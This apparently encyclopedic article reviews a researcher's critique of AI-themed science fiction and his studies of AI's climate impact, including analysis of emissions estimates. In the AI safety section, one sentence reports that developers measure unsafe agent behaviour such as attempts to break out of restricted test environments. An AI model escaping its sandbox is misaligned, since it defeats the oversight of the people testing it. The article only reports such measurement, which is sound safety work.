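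Walton admires Brian K. Hudson's "Virtually Cherokee" (2023) for different reasons. In the story, developers train an AI in the Cherokee language through interactive storytelling instead of a fixed collection of text. One character, Mr Mic, is part algorithm and part human operator, and responds to audience ratings. Hudson places AI among other nonhuman things, and the story's AI refuses to live until the mountain and the river may live too. Walton calls this a more coherent way to imagine AI as something other than a tool. But this AI is no closer to applied statistics than Klara is. Walton seems to forgive departures from real machine learning when he finds the politics interesting, which makes his standard harder for others to apply.

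A larger group of stories deals with how automated systems affect ordinary people. Walton loosely labels them "algorithmic governmentality science fiction". "Governmentality" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways institutions steer people's conduct. The characters live with platforms, scores and automated decisions, and the writers tend to speak of "the algorithm" instead of AI. Walton had been collecting such fiction since at least November 2020, when he asked readers of his blog for examples. His first list included the novel *If Then*, which he and Stainforth discussed in "Computing Utopia". He also wrote some of this fiction himself.

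The essay names 14 of these stories. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), a man keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police will send more resources to his area. Most of the systems in the stories are cruel or deadening, but a character in Dilman Dila's "Yat Madit" (2020) welcomes an AI that nobody can understand, on the grounds that nobody can manipulate it.

Some of these stories disappointed Walton too. Catherine Lacey's "Congratulations on Your Loss" (2021) combines newer technology with an older idea of tyranny. Its oppressive data system tells citizens that people matter more than any one person. Walton objected on his blog that real surveillance has often spread by flattering the individual, through personalised adverts, flexible gig work and the personal brand.

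### The DARK expert

Walton calls what recent science fiction about AI conveys "Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge", or DARK. It is anticipatory because it comes from attempts to imagine the future, and residual because most of those attempts date from the twentieth century. He calls it knowledge because it preserves hopes and possibilities that later writers have dropped, and disinformative because readers take it as a guide to the present. He admits that "misinformative" would be kinder, but chose the harsher word partly because he thinks science fiction writers can and should recognise the problem.

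He compares science fiction to a charming, semi-retired expert who has not kept up with the field. When younger colleagues mention new findings, the expert assumes they are mistaken and corrects them. The colleagues are so starstruck that they start to doubt themselves. The expert still remembers a lot about how things used to be, and could start listening at any moment.

Walton offers four "reference points" for how science fiction got into this state, but does not name a cause. Writers might stay attached to old ideas because of cognitive biases, such as the tendency to notice evidence that confirms a belief, or because of what the critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick called "strong theory", a theory that explains so much that exceptions barely affect it. Science fiction has also influenced the people who build technology, and some of that influence looks like successful prediction. The genre's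 countercultural past left it with so many contradictory futures that one can nearly always supply a name for something new.

These suggestions would explain why old stories can seem relevant to new machines, but Walton does not test any of them. In the 2023 post he had more concrete suspicions. Think tanks, universities and technology companies pay for some of the fiction, which might encourage writers to adopt their framing of a problem. Writers might also put so much effort into avoiding clichés such as robot girlfriends and machine gods that they have none left to question the industry's favourite topics. The funding theory could be checked, but the evidence may not support it. Nancy Kress's "Machine Learning" (2015), which he singles out with Liu's story for its use of real concepts, appeared in an anthology inspired and co-published by Microsoft.

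DARK is in tension with the applied science fiction that Walton and Levontin had featured in *Vector* less than a year earlier. Walton tries to make the possible benefit more precise in the companion chapter on *AI 2041*, which defines "critical design fiction" as fiction that changes the probability of the kind of event it depicts, and would have changed it differently if the author had written it differently. It must also make something it depicts less likely, or have been capable of doing so. Walton was responding to the "Torment Nexus" problem, named after a joke about a company that proudly builds the thing a novel warned against. The definition allows for warnings that fail or backfire, but nobody has a good way to measure the probabilities.

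### What the essay says about AI safety

Walton mentions AI safety twice in the essay, in quite different ways. In one passage he writes that the technology industry has been "devouring" science fiction, and that this feeds speculation and hype. He lists "AI Safety" and "AI doomerist" among the varieties of hype, along with transhumanism and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological development. He grants that these debates may prove influential, but says they represent "a very small part" of what people know or dispute about machine learning.

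The other passage is about harms that are unintended, go unnoticed or shift power from one group to another. He lists AI alignment (the effort to make systems do what people intend) and AI safety among the fields that study such harms, along with AI ethics and critical data studies. The capital letters in "AI Safety" may mean that he is referring to a movement in the first passage and a research field in the second, but he doesn't explain the difference. He never argues that people cannot lose control of AI.

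The history of the idea would not settle that question either, since a fear can begin in a novel and still be justified. Walton's own examples show this. He counts machines that apply their rules "all too literally" among the old preoccupations of science fiction, but praises Liu for writing about machines that find a shortcut in their data and miss the real goal, which is much the same failure. Loss of control is also not only a theme inherited from fiction. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that developers now measure unsafe behaviour by AI agents, including attempts to get out of restricted test environments.

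### Are the stories a fair sample?

Walton chose the stories himself and does not say how. He concentrates on short fiction published over about ten years, most of it in English, though he notes that some of the most striking exceptions are by Chinese writers. A fairer test would take every story about AI from a few magazines and have several readers classify them. It would still be hard to decide which texts count as AI narratives, a problem Slocombe (2024) examines in *AIs reading AI narratives?*.

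The 14 stories about algorithmic management are a more serious difficulty, because they show writers doing what Walton says the genre discourages. One, by Blaize M. Kaye, is called "Practical Applications of Machine Learning". Walton says that the other stories he admires succeed "despite, rather than because of" what science fiction makes easy. But if he counts bad stories against the genre while treating good ones as exceptions, no story could count in its favour, and DARK starts to look like a strong theory itself.

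His argument also needs a comparison. In the 2023 post he asked whether science fiction had been good, adequate or especially bad at thinking about machine learning "compared with most other discourses", but the essay never compares it with journalism, crime fiction or television drama. The examples support the claim that many stories about AI are out of date or confused, but they give little reason to think that science fiction is worse than other things people read.

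Walton concedes that his readings may be unfair, since some stories are just for fun and others use robots to write about racism or capitalism. He does not think science fiction is inherently worse than other writing at conveying knowledge, and he thought ChatGPT might change the genre quickly, perhaps before the essay was in print. All the stories he discusses date from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show whether it has.

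He takes back part of the concession about racism and capitalism by suggesting that science fiction may be a bad place to think about those too. His evidence is Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), in which an obnoxious drone tries to recruit factory robots to a rebellion. Walton thinks Newitz's invented world makes some banal liberal ideas about left-wing activists look more convincing than they should. This is a political disagreement with one story, which can't support a claim about the whole genre.

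The essay ends more hopefully, with what Walton calls "a candle against the DARK". Stories that are not about AI might help people understand it. Readers might learn something about chatbots from talking animals, and invented currencies might be a form of applied statistics, an idea close to the "Money as AI" chapter of his forthcoming book.

Campbell invited responses to the essay when the *SFRA Review* published it, but no direct reply seems to have appeared in print. The nearest thing to a companion piece is *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba. Grba accepts that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can validly forecast or assess technology. Grba also attacks much of the research on whether AI could cause human extinction, which Walton's essay does not examine.

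## Research on AI and the climate

Walton came to this subject from work on how to present uncertain evidence. Since 2021 he has sat on the steering committee of the Analysis under Uncertainty for Decision-Makers Network, which published a guide to visualising uncertainty that he wrote with Levontin and Kleineberg. He then worked on cloud computing, which people rent from remote data centres. One project was the study of cloud emissions with Greenpixie. Another, Future Observatory's *Designing Sustainable Digital Futures*, offered help to organisations that could not afford sustainability consultants.

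Both projects supported *The Cloud and the Climate* (Walton, Huegler and colleagues, 2024), a long report published in September 2024. It covers subjects from the cooling of data centres to the rules of carbon accounting. Walton is the first of eleven authors, who include Levontin and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The Sussex lab published the report with Climate Acuity and the Digital Humanities Climate Coalition, a small group that helps people reduce the environmental impact of their computing. Walton and colleagues recommend services that provide data on cloud emissions, and name Greenpixie, a company that sells such data. They also thank the company in the acknowledgements, which makes the connection public.

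They say that computing is not among the main causes of global warming, but that its emissions are rising when they should be falling, because data centres are multiplying faster than they are becoming more efficient. The chapters on AI are about whether its benefits to the climate could offset these emissions.

### Two distinctions

Walton and colleagues think that the AI systems that use a lot of electricity are often not the ones that help to fight climate change, although people defending AI usually talk about them together.

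The electricity increasingly goes to generative models, which produce text or images. Many of the useful climate applications use discriminative models, which classify or predict. Such a model might estimate a wind farm's output for the next day and may need very little computing. The usefulness of wind forecasts therefore doesn't justify building a data centre to run chatbots. The paper borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft.

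They also separate mitigation, which means cutting emissions to stop warming, from adaptation, which means learning to live in a warmer world. A flood warning can save lives, but it does not remove carbon from the air, so a company cannot subtract the benefit of better flood warnings from its emissions.

Walton and colleagues' main example is Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which gives figures for the carbon cost of large models and then lists environmental uses of AI, including pest control and air quality. They complain that the costs concern mitigation while the benefits mostly concern adaptation. This is overstated, because the list also includes cooling buildings more efficiently and managing heat storage, both of which can reduce emissions by saving energy. Their other complaint holds, because none of the listed uses obviously needs the large models whose carbon costs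 the report gives.

One objection is that research in one part of AI often helps another. An expert consulted anonymously for the paper said that if AI can speed up drug discovery, it can speed up decarbonisation too. The paper accepts that such spillovers happen, but points out that they can also do harm, for example by making fossil fuels cheaper to extract. That is a reason to ask for evidence in each case, but it doesn't show that the expert is wrong. The case for large models depends heavily on how good they become at research.

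### The 0.01% figure

In *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Luers, Koomey and colleagues wrote that AI caused about 0.01% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Some of them worked for Microsoft or had its funding. They mainly wanted to propose research into possible futures for AI and the climate, but other people would probably quote the figure because it had appeared in *Nature*, so Walton and colleagues tried to work out where it came from.

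The calculation seems to multiply AI's share of the electricity used by data centres and networks by their share of global emissions. AI processors use 7–11 terawatt hours of electricity a year, and data centres and networks together use 500–700, so AI accounts for between 1% and 2.2% of the total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) attributes about 0.6% of global emissions to data centres and networks. Taking 1.7% of that 0.6% gives 0.01% of global emissions.

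The 7–11 terawatt hours probably come from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries, who started from a stock analyst's forecast that Nvidia would deliver 100,000 AI servers that year. One type of server draws 6.5 kilowatts and another 10.2. If 100,000 of them ran at full power all year, they would use 5.7 or 8.9 terawatt hours. Luers and colleagues raised both numbers without explaining why. (Walton and colleagues call this an increase of "about 125%", but it is about 23%.)

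So a figure for all AI appears to cover one company's expected sales in one year. It leaves out the energy for cooling, every server installed before 2023 and every chip made by Nvidia's competitors, although de Vries suggested that Google's AI alone had used about 2 terawatt hours in 2021. The figure is too high in one respect, because it assumes that servers run at full power all the time.

The check shows that the figure is unreliable, but not that AI's emissions in 2023 were large. The true number could be ten times higher and still be only 0.1%. The criticism about growth is stronger. De Vries projected that AI would use 85–134 terawatt hours by 2027, and Luers and colleagues cited this projection but said that AI should not cause large increases in emissions in the near term. They didn't argue that de Vries's projection was too high, although earlier forecasts of data-centre electricity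 had been, as Eric Masanet, one of the *Nature* authors, had pointed out.

Luers and colleagues also wrote that it was "too early to tell" how AI would affect decarbonisation. Walton and colleagues reply that carbon dioxide accumulates, so waiting does harm. In 2020 Microsoft set itself a carbon budget meant to last until 2030. By 2024 it had used nearly all of it, and it gave AI as a reason.

### An artist's carbon footprint

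Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions of people and AI systems when writing and illustrating, and found that AI emitted 310 to 2,900 times less carbon per picture. The article appeared in *Scientific Reports*, though *The Cloud and the Climate* gives the journal as *Nature*.

The figure of 2,900 depends on how much carbon they assigned to a human artist in the United States. They assumed that a picture takes 3.2 hours, about 0.037% of a year, and assigned it 0.037% of an average American's annual footprint, which includes flights, food and heating. By the same method, 3.2 hours of sleep would have the same footprint as 3.2 hours of drawing, and a picture's footprint would fall if Americans ate less meat.

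The artist also still eats and heats a home when a client uses software instead, so those emissions continue. The calculation for AI leaves out the emissions of the person using it while they write prompts and reject bad results. Walton and colleagues add that easy image generation changes how many pictures people make, since someone may generate several before finding a good one, or illustrate a document that would otherwise have had none.

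These objections are enough to discredit the 2,900 figure, but they don't show that drawing by hand is greener, and AI might still be. Tomlinson and colleagues also made a simpler calculation, based on the electricity an artist's computer uses in 3.2 hours. Walton and colleagues call this "more promising" but don't give the result. Walton and colleagues also suggest comparing the emissions from a pound spent on an artist with those from a pound spent on AI, which would at least take account of what happens to the artist's income.

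### A review with the wrong sources

The worst case was a review of AI and climate change by Chen and colleagues (2023). Stanford's report had recommended it, and by September 2024 it had 63 citations.

Walton and colleagues looked up some of the paper's sources. To support a claim that AI makes energy use more efficient, Chen and colleagues cited one article about cutting metal parts on a lathe and another about training AI models on phones and laptops. To support a claim that AI can help to keep carbon dioxide underground, they cited an article that never mentions carbon storage. They also wrote in the abstract that about 70% of the natural gas industry used AI to improve weather forecasts, which would be unusual work for gas companies.

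A second article, on solar power, was the top result for one search on Google Scholar and had 74 citations. None of the first three sources the authors checked supported it, and one of them, from 2001, was about designing a chemical catalyst.

Walton and colleagues think it "highly likely" that careless use of AI caused most of the errors in the review, because they had seen similar mistakes in students' essays. This evidence is circumstantial, since academics were citing papers they had not read long before chatbots existed. The mismatched citations are a serious fault whatever caused them, and anyone can check them. Walton's group wrote to Chen and colleagues and then asked the publisher, Springer, to withdraw the article. Springer said it was reviewing the matter, but two months later the article was still online.

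The two bad articles show that weak work can pass peer review, collect dozens of citations and reach a widely read report, apparently without anyone noticing. Two examples can't show how common the problem is, and the authors call for a proper survey of the literature. Their phrase "a scandalous lack of rigour" is premature without one.

### The 5–10% claim and Joshi's count

The most influential estimate of AI's benefits came from a 2021 report that Google commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG estimated that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Walton and colleagues could find no method behind this figure beyond a reference to "our experience with clients". BCG's two examples had smaller savings, 3% at a steel producer and 1–1.5% at an oil and gas company. The steel project also involved a large network of new sensors and more than 200 staff, so some of the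 3% might have come from better measurement and management. A fair test would compare the project with a similar one that didn't use AI.

In late 2023 Google began repeating the figure, which caught the attention of energy researcher Ketan Joshi. He then examined 154 claims about how AI would benefit the climate. Only a quarter cited academic research, and a third gave no evidence, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. In *The AI climate hoax*, Joshi also found that most of the supposed benefit came from older and smaller kinds of machine learning. This is good support for the first distinction in *The Cloud and the Climate*, and it rests on far more cases than Walton and colleagues had.

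Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), which published Joshi's report, concludes that evidence of large benefits is weak and evidence of substantial harm is strong. The count supports only the conclusion about benefits. It also measures how well people back up their claims, and an uncited claim can still be true.

Walton had been milder when he presented the 2024 report to general readers in *Will AI save the planet?* (The Conversation, 2024). He asked whether ordinary data collection and analysis could have achieved some of AI's successes with less environmental harm. He also said that none of the people who wrote the report opposed AI or its use on environmental problems, though they had mixed views of it.

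### Sustainable AI Futures

Walton's current project, Sustainable AI Futures, is part of BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a £15.9 million programme that brings arts and humanities research into debates about AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is funding the programme from 2022 to 2028, according to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*. Walton's team studies how people use the tools meant to govern AI, and how claims about AI and the environment arise and spread. The research on these claims follows directly from the work on the 0.01% and 5–10% figures.

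In March 2026 the Sussex Digital Humanities Lab announced a series of filmed interviews, which Walton leads with Iliana Depounti, a researcher in communication and media. The guests include Joshi, Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI*, and Jamie Dobson, who wrote a book on cloud computing. Several are prominent critics of the industry, and none of the announced guests is known for estimating large climate benefits from AI.

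Walton was more even-handed in a keynote at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on 8 May 2026. The abstract of his *The Political Economy of Compute* (2026) says that advocates and critics of AI both rely on weak statistics that look more precise than they are. He also asks for a clearer comparison of AI's emissions with the global total. That comparison is a problem for some critics, because emissions that sound alarming in tonnes can be a small share of the world's total.

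He also chaired a 2026 event in London on AI and sustainability reporting, the work of disclosing a company's effects on the environment and society. Sustainable AI Futures' sign-up form, *AI and Sustainability Reporting*, describes it as a joint workshop with Digital Catapult, an organisation that promotes new technology in business. According to notes published by the web specialist Hidde, Walton acted as a time machine in one session. The participants imagined that all the problems with AI had gone by 2040, and he took them back to 2035 and then 2030 to decide what would have had to change. He and Levontin had questioned this kind of applied science fiction in *Vector*.

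In 2024 Walton and colleagues had found no evidence that generative AI was suitable for more than a few narrow parts of sustainability reporting, such as writing first drafts. Many panellists at the London event recommended it for much more, including analysis. Hidde was surprised and doubted that the benefits were worth the risk of errors. But the 2024 finding was based on that year's models, and the panellists had experience with newer ones.

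### The net-impact question

At the same event, Walton said that the common question of whether AI is a net benefit or a net harm to sustainability is the wrong one. According to Hidde, Walton objected that it groups ChatGPT with older systems that need quite different infrastructure, which is like treating planes and bicycles as one thing. Walton and his colleagues reject the question in their paper "Modelling diverse futures of AI and the climate". They recommend open data, clear statements of what is uncertain, and involving a wider range of people.

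Walton accepts weighing AI's harms against its benefits, but he objects to giving a single answer for all of AI. The 2024 report calls for better ways to weigh them for particular AI systems, and the Conversation article refers to governing "AI's net impact on the climate". In the CERN abstract, he adds that people who estimate net impact often adopt the assumptions of large American technology companies without questioning them.

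Stern and colleagues (2025) try to answer the question anyway in *Green and intelligent*, though they share some of Walton's doubts. They fault earlier estimates, including one of 5–10%, because companies that sell AI produced them and did not fully disclose their methods. According to the news site Changemakr, they still estimate that by 2035 AI could save more emissions than it adds, saving 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year and adding 0.4–1.6 billion.

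*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) sets out a framework that also allows for faster economic growth and for delays before the savings arrive. MIT Sloan, where Sterman teaches, says that he and his colleagues have built the framework into En-ROADS, a climate simulator. Walton had used another of Sterman's ideas in London, which compares the atmosphere to a bathtub filling faster than it drains. A 2026 preprint, *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, gives ranges up to 2040 instead of a single forecast, which is closer to what Walton wants. Its experts included technology company researchers, academics and people from charities.

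The most pessimistic estimate, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026), adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard economic model that links growth, emissions, temperature and the damage from warming. Tol, like Walton, works at Sussex. In this version of the model, AI raises emissions through its data centres and equipment, and by making the whole economy grow faster. Its practical uses reduce emissions, and it also helps people adapt, so each degree of warming does less damage.

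They ran the model for two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. Without AI, growth in 2100 is 1.8%. The table assumes weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100.

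| Result for 2100 | Like earlier IT | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions without AI (billion tonnes of CO2) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by faster growth | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Removed by uses of AI (implied by the total) | about 8.3 | about 12.3 |
| Annual emissions with AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

To break even, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by around 28% in the first future and 90% in the second. Ye and colleagues think this is unlikely, especially in the second.

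The computing figures may be too high, because Ye and colleagues based the AI sector's starting emissions of 220 million tonnes on estimates for data centres around 2020, when most of what data centres did was not AI. For comparison, 0.01% of global emissions is about 5 million tonnes. But a rough check suggests that even if computing produced no emissions, growth would still add more than the uses of AI remove, by about 4.5 billion tonnes in the first future and 9 billion in the second.

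This also means the finding is partly about growth. In a model like this, almost any invention that made the world richer would increase emissions unless governments did more to limit them. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Stern and colleagues counted computing and the direct uses of AI but not its effect on the whole economy, and they looked only as far as 2035.

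Walton's objection applies to part of this work. Ye and colleagues separate mitigation from adaptation, as *The Cloud and the Climate* recommends. But their model has only one AI sector, with one level of carbon intensity, so it treats a chatbot and a wind forecast as the same product, and a government can't use it to decide which kinds of AI to encourage. Their estimate of what AI saves is a midpoint between figures from Stern and colleagues and the IEA, so any weakness in those figures also affects the estimate.

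An estimate for AI as a whole can still measure total emissions, which are what warm the planet. Walton's own comparison with transport shows this. Governments add up the emissions from planes, buses and cars, and the sum is useful, although nobody would use it to decide whether to build a cycle lane. It would be wrong to defend one system by citing the average of all of them, a habit Walton has criticised since 2024.

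The most practical result from Ye and colleagues hardly depends on distinguishing between kinds of AI. With weak climate policy, the climate costs of AI cancel about a fifth of its economic gains in the first future and a quarter in the second. With the best carbon tax found in their model, they cancel less than 4% in either. Such a tax would also help to sort AI in the way Walton proposes, because an AI model that burned more fossil fuel would cost more to run. He and his colleagues want governments to go further, by limiting the use of computing and sharing it out more fairly.
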